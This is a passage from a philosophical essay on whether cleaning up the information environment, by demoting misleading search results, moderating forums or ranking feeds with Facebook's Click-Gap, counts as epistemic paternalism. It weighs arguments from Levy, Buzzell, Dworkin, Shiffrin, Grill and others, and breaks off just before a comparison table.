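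Joshi illustrates this with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, who was about to expose Wadsworth's insurance fraud. He wants Peacock to believe it too, but he worries that she will read too much into Green's bitter divorce from Scarlett. So he tells her about the evidence against Wadsworth, but not that someone saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But Mustard doesn't realise that she also knows Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If she had heard about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was in on the fraud.

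A similar case could arise if the garlic page included, among its bad advice, a true warning that garlic capsules can make bleeding more likely. Imagine a reader who takes the capsules for colds, along with blood pressure tablets and a drug to prevent blood clots. If the page ranked third, she might come to doubt her blood pressure tablets, but she would learn that the capsules were a risk. Moving it to fortieth place leaves her right about the tablets but wrong about the capsules. Whether she is better off depends on which belief matters more, and the platform does not know that she takes the tablets or the capsules.

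To avoid such results, a regulator would need to know a good deal:

- It would need expertise in the subject of the claim.
- It would need expertise in any other subject that the same evidence bears on.
- It would need a fair idea of what its audience already knows, since that affects what people will conclude with or without the item.

Expertise is usually narrow, which leads to what Joshi calls the problem of containment. Suppose someone persuades a conservative climate sceptic by emphasising the new jobs that climate laws will create. The sceptic may come to accept the science but also wrongly believe that cutting emissions involves no economic sacrifice. To prevent this, a climate scientist would have to make judgements about economics, which is outside their expertise. As for the audience's existing beliefs, Joshi cites research showing that partisans misjudge what their opponents think,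 and that the people most active in persuading others misjudge it more.

Joshi expects hiding one piece of evidence to harm a person's other beliefs more often than it improves them. People are mostly good at seeing what new evidence supports, he argues, so having less of it tends to leave them worse off. This makes his argument strongest against hiding genuine evidence that people are likely to misread. It is weaker against hiding fake journals, since losing an invented result does little harm. Joshi also allows that judges may keep some evidence from juries, because a juror's other beliefs matter little compared with reaching the right verdict.

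Physical clean-ups can also have unexpected effects. In 2000, Washington, D.C. changed the disinfectant in its water to reduce harmful by-products, and the new chemical caused lead to leach from the city's old pipes. Engineers could find out what had gone wrong by testing the tap water, but a platform that has demoted a page has no similar way to test its readers' other beliefs.

### Polluters who fight back

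So far the regulator's problem has been a lack of knowledge. Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, objects that Levy also neglects power. Some people pollute because it benefits them, and they will resist any attempt to clean up. They also try to influence who the public thinks is competent and well-meaning, so they may persuade people that the regulator is the real polluter.

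Dutilh Novaes uses the example of Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, and his supporters ran systematic disinformation campaigns against the country's reliable electronic voting system, and the Supreme Court took measures to counter them. A bitter political fight followed. Dutilh Novaes attributes the court's ability to respond to a political system in which the branches of government still balanced one another, which better nudges could not have supplied.

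In a review of *Bad Beliefs*, Schliesser (2022) argues that governments have to deal with powerful interests before or during a clean-up, because any that survive it will find new ways to pollute. He also doubts that there is an uncontroversial "we" who could do the cleaning.

In his published reply, Levy says that his book does address politics, because it concerns how the informational environment is structured. But he agrees that nobody has a right to be optimistic about his proposals in the face of such resistance, and he is "deeply pessimistic" about whether even better ones would make much difference. This concedes most of the objection, and he still doesn't explain who would push his journal reforms through against the publishers who profit from the present arrangement.

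By the 1920s many American cities had restricted lead pipes, and the Lead Industries Association, a trade body, went on to campaign for their use. The comparison with pollution should therefore have led epistemic environmentalists to expect organised opposition. Information differs from lead mainly in that someone who spreads false stories can spread one about the regulator, whereas a lead company could not use lead to turn people against the health inspector.

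### Buzzell on the health of the whole system

Buzzell wants to keep the comparison but apply it to the whole system instead of to single items. He borrows a case from the conservationist Aldo Leopold. Government policy encouraged people to kill the wolves on the Kaibab plateau in Arizona. The deer then multiplied, ate most of the plants they lived on, and starved. Someone who considered only whether wolves harm deer would have got the policy wrong.

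Buzzell considers an information system healthy when people can safely rely on what they have to rely on, such as signs of who is speaking. The same item can therefore be harmless in one place and harmful in another. A faked video does no damage on a forum for parodies, but many faked videos in the news would make all video less useful as evidence. An item can also be harmful without being false. Buzzell imagines a community that writes and discusses its own stories about a television series. If somebody floods it with machine-written stories, the community has too many to discuss, and few of them are worth discussing.

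This makes him wary of filtering. Labelling some suspected fakes can lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is true, or to trust the whole source less. In 2022 Google began marking some searches as "rapidly evolving topics", and some communities saw the notice as a sign of censorship. Removal can also leave a gap. When news organisations in the United States agreed to withhold a whistleblower's name, people who searched for it found little reliable material, which made it easier for false stories to take hold.

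Buzzell prefers remedies that deal with causes. His model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It addressed both the supply of the damaging chemicals and the demand for them, and it set different requirements for richer and poorer countries. A comparable measure for information might require political advertisements to name their funders, or make it harder for one person to use hundreds of false accounts to imitate a crowd. Such rules apply regardless of content, so enforcing them doesn't require deciding which claims are true.

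On this approach, the search platform would investigate why the garlic page had reached third place. Perhaps the ranking rewarded pages that people click on, or the site had paid others to link to it. If the platform changed its ranking rule, the page might fall along with many others, without any staff member having judged its advice.

The approach also has weaknesses. Ecologists can count deer, but there is no agreed measure of an information system's health, and Buzzell accepts that we know little about the indirect effects of intervening in one. The approach doesn't avoid value judgements either, since anyone who calls the story-writing community healthier without the machines has taken a view about what the community is for. Finally, a single falsehood sometimes does enormous damage. A false report of a massacre during a war may need correcting within hours, which reforming the advertising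 rules will not achieve.

### Removing things and providing them

Schliesser raises a different difficulty for the pollution model. Talk of repair and restoration suggests that the environment was once clean, but people start out ignorant about many subjects. Taking the lead out of a city's water leaves people with clean water to drink, but a search engine that removes every false page about a rare disease may leave a patient with no results at all.

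Under the infrastructure model, governments and others would supply what is missing by building libraries, keeping archives, and providing reliable defaults. These defaults are sound information that people get without having to look for it, such as a health service's own page at the top of a medical search. Even lead in drinking water is partly an infrastructure problem, since the lasting solution is to replace the pipes.

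Most of the objections above apply less to providing resources, chiefly because mistakes are easier to correct. A librarian also has to judge what is worth having, and in 1960 might have bought only books that blamed ulcers on acid. But the bacterial research would still have been in the archive for anyone who doubted those books. Readers keep all the evidence they had, so they are less likely to end up in Peacock's position. Joshi takes a further suggestion from the philosopher Endre Begby. If an expert thinks readers will misinterpret a piece of evidence, the expert can tell them that researchers have already taken it into account, and readers can then weigh the evidence and the advice together.

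Providing information also carries some risk. The sceptic who came to believe that climate laws are painless had been given a one-sided selection of evidence, though nobody had taken any evidence away. A hostile government can also cut a library's budget with less public attention than it would attract by banning a book.

Providing more of something that others can imitate is not enough either. Someone who cannot tell real journals from fake ones gains little from another hundred real ones. A public register of journals that really review their papers would be more useful. It would serve much of the same purpose as Levy's list of illegitimate journals without accusing anybody of fraud. But a careless register could exclude honest journals from poorer countries, much as the journalists did. Several of his other proposals, such as publishing failed replications, already add to what people can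 find out.

The two models differ most clearly where there is room for everything. A library can buy a book on blood pressure and keep the one on garlic. But only one page can be third in a search engine's results, and few readers look far below that. If the platform leaves the garlic page alone and puts 37 good pages above it, the page still drops from third place to fortieth.

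## When is improving a shared environment not paternalism?

Hardly anyone thinks a water company treats its customers like children when it filters a reservoir. If cleaning up information were the same kind of work, the charge of paternalism would fail however far the garlic page fell. A defender of the new ranking can give four reasons for thinking so:

- Bad pages harm people who never chose to read them.
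- Users would accept a rule against such pages for their own purposes, because everyone does better when everyone complies.
- A lower ranking is too weak an influence, or too easy to avoid, to replace a reader's judgement.
- People need a decent supply of information before anyone can hold them responsible for their choices.

A measure can pass on one of these grounds and fail on the other three, so it matters which one its defender relies on.

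### Harm to other people

The page that compares vitamins with the measles vaccine puts other people's children at risk. If a platform demotes the page to protect those children, rather than for the reader's own good, it is not acting paternalistically on Dworkin's definition.

How far this reasoning extends depends on who gets hurt. Buzzell imagines a government that requires masks to stop people infecting one another. If it turned out that masks protect only the wearer, the only remaining justification for the rule would be the wearer's own safety. Buzzell thinks the rule would then be paternalistic, even though nobody had intended it to be. This departs from Dworkin's definition, which concerns what the policymaker believed, but it makes the charge of paternalism harder to avoid.

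Almost anything that harms one person also burdens someone else. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense. In his 1972 essay, Dworkin calls this reasoning very dubious. A platform could make the same argument about the garlic page, since stroke patients fill hospital beds, but if such burdens were always enough to rule out paternalism, no law would be paternalistic. A fairer test is whether the harm to bystanders would justify the measure even if readers themselves could not be harmed. Action on the measles page easily passes this test, while action on the garlic page almost certainly doesn't.

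Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, thinks that removing misinformation is epistemic paternalism, even though stopping somebody who is about to tell a lie does not seem paternalistic and deleting false posts might seem similar. Aird points out that Ahlstrom-Vij's definition concerns interference with inquiry, whether the missing material is true or false, and that some people want to see all the material, including what is false, when they inquire. The definition also allows for mixed aims, so a measure can still meet it if it protects other people as well.

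Aird is right about the definition, but it is so broad that even a newspaper editor who rejects a misleading opinion piece may be an epistemic paternalist. Buzzell objects that much ordinary editing and moderating would then need special justification. A critic who uses this definition still has to explain what is wrong with the particular measure.

### A rule for a hundred people

The argument from self-binding comes from Dworkin's essay, which uses the example of a law against working more than forty hours a week. The workers may all want shorter hours, though each would gain by working longer while the others kept to the limit. The law would then "give effect to" their own judgement, in a phrase Dworkin takes from Mill, even if it may look as though lawmakers have decided what is good for them. Compulsion assures each worker that the others will comply.

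Suppose 100 people belong to a neighbourhood news channel, and each has an unchecked story to share. Sharing it is worth 3 to that member, because sharing is fun and checking is a chore. But each shared story makes the channel less reliable, which leaves every member, including the one who shared it, 0.1 worse off. If everyone shares, each member ends up with 3 − (100 × 0.1) = −7. If nobody shares, everyone stays at 0. Yet each member does better by 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 if they share, whatever the others do. So they all share, though they would all prefer that nobody did.

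Appealing to their consciences would not help much, because a member who stops while the other 99 continue drops from −7 to −9.9. A rule with a fine of more than 2.9 would take everybody from −7 to 0 and give them the reliable channel they wanted. It would not correct anybody's thinking, because no member had made a mistake.

The rule need not cover everybody. If 31 members agreed to stop sharing, each would end at −6.9, slightly better than when all 100 shared. The 69 who kept sharing would do better still, at −3.9, which might make the agreement hard to keep. Still, the result shows why a group such as journals could adopt a common standard without waiting for a government to impose one on the rest.

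The sums show that the members have a reason to accept the rule, but not that they have accepted it. If a moderator imposed it for their benefit without asking them, that could meet all three conditions for paternalism in Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry: interference, no consent, and concern for the members' own good. A moderator can ask 100 members whether they accept a rule, but a platform with a billion users has to guess or find some way for them to give their views.

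A shared goal is also not enough to rule out paternalism. Dworkin points out that a motorcyclist who refuses a helmet usually values avoiding injury, but values riding without a helmet more, or underestimates the danger. Similarly, most people want true beliefs, but they may not want them enough to give up what a rule would take away. The figures in the example already include everything the members care about, and no real platform has such figures.

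### Members who do not share the aim

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 do not mind false news, so other people's stories do them no harm. Under the rule, each of them loses 3, or 60 in all, and gains nothing. But their 20 stories harm each of the other 80 members by 2, or 160 in all. The 80 can bind themselves to the rule, which takes each of them from −7 to −2. To reach 0, they have to bind the 20 as well, and the only reason they can give for that is the harm to the 80.

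That may be a good reason, but the moderators should not tell the 20 that the rule is in their interest. The 80 could also compensate the 20 in return for their agreement. If each of the 80 contributed 0.75, they would cover the whole 60 and each still be 1.25 better off, and the 20 would have no grounds for complaint.

Most disputes about online content involve some people like these 20. Buzzell nevertheless counts many restrictions as self-binding. He argues that people who advertise accept the rules of advertising, and that people who join a forum accept that moderators may delete crude or unproductive posts. They may dislike a particular decision, but it does not violate their autonomy as long as it fits the purposes for which they gave the moderators power.

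This stretches the idea beyond Dworkin's use of it. Dworkin also discusses citizens who accept a system of government whose representatives may sometimes protect them from themselves, which he describes as close to a blank cheque. He considers measures taken under it still paternalistic, and thinks the agreement helps to show that they are justified. He also warns that a dispute over what rational people would agree to may be a disguised dispute about values. Someone who joins a forum with published rules has agreed to something fairly definite, but using a search engine involves very little agreement.

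Suppose instead that the unchecked stories go to a separate channel. Everyone who joins knows what it contains, and nobody else reads it or suffers from it. The harm now requires the victim's cooperation, which is how Dworkin distinguishes cigarettes from factory smoke. If the moderators stop a member from posting, the member can reply, as Dworkin's manufacturer might, that no one is complaining. The only reason left for closing the channel is the good of its readers, so closing it would be paternalistic. Dworkin suggests that such a measure may need an especially strong justification, because the people who lose their liberty cannot even console themselves that they benefit.

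Some readers might ask for the restriction themselves, as Odysseus did when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. If a reader has told an app to hide a channel for a month, keeping it hidden on the third day is not paternalistic, even if the reader wants it back by then.

### Influence that people can avoid

Buzzell thinks paternalism needs special justification only when it leaves people no room to use their own judgement, so he asks whether they can get the information elsewhere. When only the government holds a state secret, people have no other source, but a public health campaign leaves them free to look up the research.

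Search engines are a less obvious case because nobody can read the whole web. Readers have to depend on some ranking, so the alternative to a search engine's ranking is a different one. Buzzell suggests letting people choose another filter, or at least showing them how the present one works. A platform that let its users switch off the reliability ratings would have a fairly good answer to the herbalist.

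The switch would be a weaker answer to everybody else, since people use a switch only if they know about it and think they might need it. In the experiment with imitation Reddit feeds, few participants said that a post's position had influenced them. The herbalist is the person most likely to look for the switch, because they strongly disagree with the ranking, while a casual reader probably won't look for it.

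An influence can also be strong without removing any options. Buzzell adapts Mill's story of the unsafe bridge. The police turn a traveller back, and he says he will swim instead. Before he can, they make him watch a safety video about the river, which ends by reminding him of his friends and family, and he changes his mind. He was free to swim the whole time, but he could not avoid a message that experts had designed to dissuade him. Buzzell notes that such contests become uneven when one side has enormous quantities of data.

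An influence weak enough to be harmless can still be useful, because small effects on each person can add up. This happened with the accuracy advertisements, which hardly constrained any single user. The defence suits prompts much better than demotion, because very few readers scroll down to a result demoted to fortieth place.

### Levy on responsibility

In 2018, Levy addressed people who oppose rules on sugar or serving sizes and say that individuals should take responsibility for their own health. He argued that this commits them to a different kind of regulation:

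- People are responsible for a choice only if they know enough about its likely results, or could reasonably be expected to find out.
- When the signs of expertise are unreliable, ordinary people cannot reasonably be expected to find out.
- Making those signs reliable again will probably require regulating the institutions that produce and report research.

Levy compares regulation to a bump in a rug, which people can move but not flatten. Opponents can keep food unregulated only by accepting regulation of science and publishing.

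He deliberately uses an undemanding account of responsibility, under which ignorant people can still be to blame if they ought to have known better. His examples are meant to show that people fail to meet even this standard through no fault of their own. In 2016, many people took a statement by the American College of Pediatricians to represent the country's paediatricians. The college is a small, socially conservative group, and the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics took a different view. A parent who confused the two had not been especially careless.

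This is a good argument against the people it addresses, because anyone who wants patients to answer for their own choices has a reason to want them well informed. But some ways of informing people may still be paternalistic. Levy accepts that some readers will find his reforms unacceptably so, and that the reforms might plausibly count as a nudge to ordinary people.

Dworkin says that laws requiring truthful advertising are not paternalistic, because they provide information that rational people want when making a decision. It would be silly to complain that a borrower has lost the liberty to take out a loan without knowing the true rate of interest. A law against high interest rates is different, because it also stops borrowers who know the rate and want the loan. Levy's attack on fake journals resembles the advertising laws, since it helps readers see what they are getting. But demoting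 the garlic page also makes it harder to find for people who know exactly what it is.

It is also unclear how well informed people have to be. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* describes a similar problem for soft paternalism, which permits interference with choices that are not fully voluntary. Few choices are, so somebody has to decide how voluntary a choice must be, and they may set the standard too high for groups they already distrust. Begon also cites Richard Arneson's point that some people's settled values include a liking for impulsive decisions. An official who thought that people could not be responsible until they accepted medical advice might never stop preparing them for responsibility. Levy's argument supports making good evidence available and easy to recognise. If people can recognise it and still ignore it, they have met his condition, and his argument gives no reason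 to do more.

### Buzzell's three cases

Buzzell concludes that nearly all effective ways of protecting a democracy's information environment are either self-binding or stewardship, which means managing a shared resource on behalf of the people who depend on it. He discusses several cases to support his view that very few are properly paternalistic.

In an example from the philosopher Daniella Meehan, your flatmate has begun to read only a narrow range of highly partisan news. You offer him a discount on a subscription to a trusted newspaper, warn him about his sources, and leave neutral news programmes on the television. Buzzell considers this a good candidate for genuine epistemic paternalism, because you want to improve your flatmate's beliefs in general and not just to get him to do something. But other people, including you, rely on what he tells them, so Buzzell would rather say that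 you are looking after something shared, provided that you are not censoring what he reads. The charge of paternalism would be much stronger if you had overwhelming control over his news.

"Steward" is a slightly generous description, because a steward has to answer to the people he serves, and nobody has told the flatmate why the television is always on.

Buzzell's verdict on the accuracy prompt is more convincing. The prompt interrupts people who are about to share an article, mainly to protect those who would otherwise receive it, so most of its justification is preventing harm to others. Users might also adopt such prompts as a rule for themselves, although Buzzell admits they could disagree about what counts as accurate and when accuracy matters.

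The remaining case is scientific communication. Dan Kahan, who studies how the public understands science, describes experts who notice a small pocket of misinformation and discuss it so anxiously that they make it seem important. He wants professionals to manage such messages centrally. Buzzell gives two reasons why this need not be paternalistic. First, the influence is weak, because determined people can still look up the research themselves. Second, he cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defines paternalism as taking over, for a person's benefit, what properly belongs to that person's domain of judgement. Buzzell argues that assessing evidence one has no training in falls outside that domain, at least where misjudging it would do harm.

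The point about training would excuse far too much, because paternalists have always concentrated on matters in which they thought other people incompetent. Buzzell himself mentions officials who withhold information about environmental toxins to prevent panic, and says this has the same structure. Residents may be unable to follow a toxicology report, but whether to stay in the area is still their decision, and they need to know about the toxins to make it.

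### People who would have done better

Even a good measure may leave some people with worse beliefs than they would have had without it. Ahlstrom-Vij calls these people epistemic outliers. Suppose that demoting the garlic page improves the beliefs of 950 readers out of 1,000, makes no difference to 30, and leaves 20 worse off. One of the 20 might be the woman who needed the page's warning about garlic capsules.

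Ahlstrom-Vij uses such people to distinguish epistemic paternalism from what he calls epistemic utilitarianism. Epistemic paternalism has to benefit everyone it interferes with, whereas epistemic utilitarianism aims at the common good and can leave some people worse off. On these figures, the new ranking fails as epistemic paternalism but may do very well as epistemic utilitarianism. Buzzell takes this as another reason why the objection from paternalism does not apply to most environmental measures, which only have to be good enough overall.

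A practice can, it seems, be paternalistic even if it fails to benefit some people, because Ahlstrom-Vij defines paternalism partly by its purpose. A doctor who lies to a patient for the patient's good has acted paternalistically even if the lie does harm. A platform that hopes to help all 1,000 of its readers but fails with 20 is in the same position. Only a platform that expects outliers and goes ahead anyway has stopped acting for each reader's benefit. In that case, the 20 can complain instead that they bear the burden of improving other people's beliefs. The platform may have an answer to that complaint, but it would need to show more than that it was not being paternalistic.

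Some measures produce fewer outliers than others. Buzzell points out that no search engine user can claim they would have done better with no filter, though they may have done better with a different one. Letting readers choose between rankings would therefore help many of the 20. Requiring pages to show who paid for them would probably leave very few people worse informed, because it takes nothing away.

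### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock argues that interfering with competent adults purely to improve their beliefs is very hard to justify as a distinct kind of paternalism, because there are only two explanations of why better beliefs are worth having.

One is that they make people's lives go better. But if wellbeing is what matters, epistemic paternalism is just a branch of ordinary paternalism, like paternalism about dental health. And it would sometimes have to make people's beliefs worse. Telling patients about a drug's side effects can cause them, and an inflated opinion of oneself may help to prevent depression. Bullock also mentions American officials who exaggerated the dangers of drugs. If the exaggerations had done people more good than harm, a paternalist of this kind could not object that they were false. Similarly, a platform that demoted the garlic page purely for its readers' health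 would have just as much reason to promote a false story about people dying after missing one tablet.

The other explanation is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Their value would then have to outweigh a person's claim to decide whether others may interfere. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in quantum mechanics and will never have any use for it. Even if the sleeper woke up knowing the subject, they could reasonably be annoyed.

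Ahlstrom-Vij hopes to avoid this weighing by permitting interference only when there are no other reasons against it. Bullock replies that competent adults' claim to be left alone is always such a reason. The restriction would also rule out some interference that seems justified. In one of Bullock's cases, a pregnant woman named Daphne has been told that her child may have up to a one-in-four chance of a fatal genetic disease. She has decided not to learn her test result and is becoming more and more anxious. The result shows no risk. Bullock thinks that telling her is probably right, although it goes against her wishes.

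Environmentalists can avoid the dilemma if they are not acting for the individual's own epistemic good. Buzzell argues that people have a shared interest in being able to rely on one another for knowledge, which is different from an interest in improving any one person. A measure that serves this shared interest protects other people too. The same interest rules out the false story about the tablets, because the story would damage the reliability it was supposed to protect. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would find it harder to explain why the story is ruled out, since a false story might frighten parents into vaccinating their children. But this argument does not help anyone who wants to close the separate channel for the sake of its willing readers.

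### The same cases on Shiffrin's definition

On Shiffrin's definition, the charge of paternalism depends on whether someone substitutes their own supposedly better judgement for another person's, so citing harm to others does less to answer the charge. The table applies Dworkin's and Shiffrin's definitions to the cases above.

| Measure | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | Paternalistic for Shiffrin? |
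|---|---|---|
| A sharing rule that all 100 members accept | No, because they consent | No, because it carries out their own judgement |
| Extending the rule to 20 members who do not mind false news | No, because it prevents harm to others | Only if the moderators act because they think the 20 judge badly |
| Closing the separate channel to protect willing readers | Yes | Yes |
| Improving the flatmate's news | Probably not, because it hardly interferes with him | Probably, if you are taking charge of what he sees |
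| The accuracy prompt | No, because it mainly protects others | Probably not, because users still judge for themselves |
| The managed science message | Doubtful, because it also protects others and the research stays available | Yes, where it withholds what people need for their own decisions |

On Shiffrin's definition, moderators may be acting paternalistically if they justify the rule for the 20 by saying "you can't tell what is true", because they are claiming to judge better than the 20 do. They make no such claim if they say "your stories are harming the rest of us", even though the rule, the fine and the harm to the other 80 are the same in both cases.

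Shiffrin's definition is hard to apply without first deciding what people have a right to control. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, suggests a simpler right. Competent adults may act purely or mainly for their own good, and anyone else needs their permission to do so. Groll imagines Fatima, who is losing her hearing and wants to go to a very loud concert. She can only get there in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. Groll thinks Rob wrongs her even though the keys are his, because he acts for her good without caring whether she wants him to. A platform that claims it can order its own results however it likes is in much the same position as Rob.

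Groll does not object to presents or donations to charity. People who give them normally assume the help is welcome, and would hesitate if they learned it was not. This suggests a way to tell stewardship from paternalism. If the flatmate asks you to stop leaving the news on and you turn it off, you have a fair claim to be a steward. A platform has a much weaker claim if it gives readers no way to refuse the reliability ratings and would not care if they wanted to, unless it can show that the ratings protect somebody else.

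## Can calling a measure environmental hide its paternalism?

On most definitions, a platform that acts to protect other people is not being paternalistic, so it has a motive to look for other people to protect. The bioethicist James Childress sees the same temptation in health policy. *The Ethics of Cognitive Security* (Buzzell, 2023) quotes his warning that policymakers may "highjack the language and norms of public health to cover private harms". A private harm is one that falls on the person who took the risk, such as a smoker's own lung cancer.

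The temptation to call a measure environmental is strong because critics can use the word "paternalism" to dismiss a policy without assessing it further, as a briefing from the NCCHPP, a Canadian public health centre, notes. They do not always use the word accurately. Parry, Tahzib and Begon (2022), in *Perspectives on Paternalism and Public Health*, recall that Edwin Chadwick was pressing for basic sanitation in 1854 when the London *Times* said it would rather risk cholera than be "bullied into health". Cholera spreads through a shared water supply, so Chadwick had good grounds to answer that he was dealing with a hazard in a shared environment, but an official with a much weaker case can give the same answer.

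As the argument for motorcycle helmets showed, it is usually easy to find a benefit to somebody else. Wilson (2011), in *Why It's Time to Stop Worrying About Paternalism in Health Policy*, imagines a minister who raises the tax on alcohol. He may want people to drink less for their own sake, but also want to reduce violence, raise revenue and make a name for himself. He could truthfully announce that the tax will reduce violence and not mention the drinkers' health.

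Vocabulary can also help hide paternalism. According to *Surveillance for the "New" Public Health* (2021), people now call rising rates of diabetes an "epidemic", to be met with measures that include environmental design, although diabetes is not contagious. The word "pollution" can likewise suggest that bystanders are being harmed before anyone has checked whether they are.

### Fluoride in the reservoir

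Filtering a reservoir seemed to be the clearest case of improving a shared supply without insulting anybody. But many water companies also add fluoride, which protects teeth against decay. It reaches the same customers through the same pipes, but it mainly benefits each drinker separately. One resident's stronger enamel does nothing for a neighbour, apart from a small saving on public dental care.

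Refusing fluoridated water is expensive because an ordinary carbon filter removes little fluoride, so a resident who objects has to install a better system or buy bottled water. Delivering fluoride through a shared water supply is therefore no defence against the charge of paternalism. If anything, it strengthens the charge, because an objector could simply choose not to take a fluoride tablet.

This also casts some doubt on the original example, since removing lead from water mostly benefits each drinker too. The removal is unobjectionable probably because practically every customer wants the lead out, which would be just as true if the company delivered the water in bottles. Defenders of the search platform who compare it to a water company assume similar agreement among the platform's users without having shown that it exists.

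Fluoridation may still be justified. In *Individual liberty in public health*, Grill counts it among the very reasonable policies that strict opponents of paternalism would seem to have to reject, and he takes this as a reason to doubt such strict opposition. A council that agrees with him can tell residents that fluoride is good for their teeth and that the benefit is worth overriding some objections. Residents could then debate the council's real reason, which they cannot do if it talks only about the shared water supply.

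### Paternalistic towards whom?

Some philosophers deny that fluoridation is paternalistic. Dworkin wrote in 1983 that the majority want fluoride for their own benefit, and that the restriction on the minority is imposed for the majority's sake, not for the objectors' own good.

Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, finds this reasoning insufficient. A policymaker might fluoridate the water to win a bet, but that motive would not settle whether the policy is justified. More importantly, the objectors still lose an option against their will. On Dworkin's view, a majority with a passion for self-discipline could impose a strict health regime on everyone without it counting as paternalistic.

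Grill (2018) suggests in *Paternalism by and towards Groups* that one measure can be paternalistic towards some people and not towards others. A law that keeps unsafe chainsaws out of the shops is paternalistic towards a libertarian who would rather judge the danger personally, but not towards the majority who are glad of the law. This seems right, and it means that a platform cannot answer some users' complaint of paternalism by pointing out that most users support the measure.

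The other side can reply that a restriction may be a "proportionate collateral effect" of a policy that has to cover everybody, an idea that *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* attributes to the legal scholar John Coggon. Some would not call such a restriction paternalism, since it isn't meant to improve the objectors' wellbeing. Wilson adds that a city could lay separate pipes to the objectors' houses, but only at a prohibitive cost, and that no government could function if every citizen had a veto.

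We can check whether treating the objectors is really a side effect by imagining a cheap filter that removes fluoride at the tap. A council that cares only about the willing residents should be happy to let the others fit one. If the council forbids the filter because the objectors' teeth need fluoride too, it is being paternalistic towards them.

A search engine or social media feed already assembles a page for each user, so it could easily let objectors keep the old ranking. A platform that refuses therefore needs some reason other than the difficulty of exempting individuals, such as the danger that the measles page poses to other people's children.

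Even the majority's support may count for less than it seems, because, as Grill points out, people sometimes favour a restriction for other people's good. Suppose that 70 users out of 100 support a filter against misinformation and 30 oppose it. If 55 of the supporters think they would never believe a false story but others would, only 15 are asking for protection for themselves. The other 55 are closer to paternalists than to people who have bound themselves by a rule. Grill would still give their support some weight, since they accept the filter on their own feeds, but he considers giving it less. Such users may be common, judging by the journalists who believed that fake journals fooled only their colleagues. A platform that wants to claim its users' consent should ask whether they want the filter for themselves.

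### De Marneffe's test

The political philosopher Peter de Marneffe has proposed a test that takes account of both the reasons people had for a policy and the reasons that could justify it. A policy is paternalistic towards a group only if both of these are true:

- The government has the policy only because people in the political process believed that it would benefit that group.
- Nobody could fully justify the policy without counting that benefit.

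A ban on smoking in restaurants is not paternalistic under this test. Waiters breathe the smoke for whole shifts, and the harm to them would justify the ban even if cigarettes did smokers no harm. Some legislators may have voted for the ban hoping smokers would quit, but that doesn't make it paternalistic.

New York's ban on smoking in parks does much worse. According to a commentary from Boston University, the city could not support the claim that second-hand smoke endangers people in parks. Thomas Farley, then the city's health commissioner, said instead that children should not be allowed to see people smoking. This reason concerns other people, but it is weak, since it would equally justify stopping adults from drinking wine at a pavement table. If it is not enough, only the benefit to smokers could justify the ban. And if the ban's supporters were really trying to make smokers quit,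 a suspicion raised in the commentary, the ban fails the test. The change of reason is some evidence for that suspicion, because a city concerned only about second-hand smoke would have had no reason to pursue the ban once that argument failed.

The evidence is not conclusive, however. The test is hard to apply because it depends partly on motives, which an official who has given in to Childress's temptation is hiding. Buzzell, as his example of masks showed, would leave motives out and look only at which reasons could legitimately justify a policy. That makes the test much easier for an outsider to use, since citizens can examine a justification without knowing an official's motives.

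Policies that need both kinds of reason raise a further problem. Suppose the loss of liberty under a rule has a weight of 10, while its benefits have a weight of 6 for other people and 7 for the people it restricts. Neither benefit outweighs the loss alone, but together they do. De Marneffe's test allows us to call the rule paternalistic. Wilson objects that, by the same reasoning, we could call it non-paternalistic, because the rule also can't be justified without the benefits to others.

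Environmental language also misleads people most easily in these mixed cases. An official who mentions only the 6 says nothing false but leaves out the benefit without which the rule would not be worth having.

Wilson would stop asking whether policies are paternalistic. He argues that forbidding paternalistic reasons while allowing equally severe restrictions for other reasons gives officials a reason to redefine their goals. He would instead ask how much the restricted choices matter to people, how coercive the measure is, how many people object and what good it does. Officials would then gain nothing by relabeling a measure. But these questions also leave out part of the original complaint. In Shiffrin's example, a colleague breaks in to put someone's question better. The questioner loses very little by any of Wilson's criteria but still has reason to be annoyed.

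### Facebook's Click-Gap

In April 2019 Facebook began using a measure called Click-Gap to help rank posts in its News Feed. Click-Gap compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with the traffic it gets from the internet as a whole. Suppose two health sites each get 10,000 visits a day from Facebook, but one gets another 40,000 from elsewhere and the other gets only 200. The second site seems to have found a way to succeed on Facebook without attracting many readers elsewhere, so Facebook ranks its posts lower without any staff member having to decide whether its articles are true.

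Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, defend the change as justified epistemic paternalism, by which they mean acting to improve what people know or believe regardless of their wishes. They do not think the change meets Dworkin's definition of paternalism, because it does not interfere with users' liberty or autonomy.

Their argument adapts an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A platform may change its product without asking anyone, they suggest, as long as nobody affected could reasonably reject the way it treats them. They try this out on two other decisions by Facebook:

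- In 2018 it stopped apps from reading the details of users' events. This was a nuisance for people who liked to copy events into their calendars, but it protected others from having apps read their private information without permission. Castro and colleagues think nobody could reasonably reject it.
- For a week in 2012 it removed some of the cheerful posts, or some of the gloomy ones, from the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their moods would change. It told none of them. They could reasonably reject this, because Facebook used them without their permission and had no better reason than curiosity.

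Castro and colleagues think Click-Gap is much more like the change to event details. Users can still read and post what they like. Most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so on reflection they would endorse the beliefs they form when less misinformation reaches them. The harm that false stories do, including the return of measles to the United States, also counts in Click-Gap's favor.

This argument is fairly convincing for users who want accurate news and have never thought about how Facebook orders it, but less so for users who would object. Castro and colleagues say that such a light measure will not change the mind of someone determined to oppose vaccines. That may be true, but people don't have a reason to accept an attempt to influence them just because it will fail.

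### The same change as pollution control

Suppose Facebook had instead announced the change by saying that low-quality sites were polluting a feed that people all over the world share, and that Click-Gap would reduce their emissions. The table compares the two descriptions.

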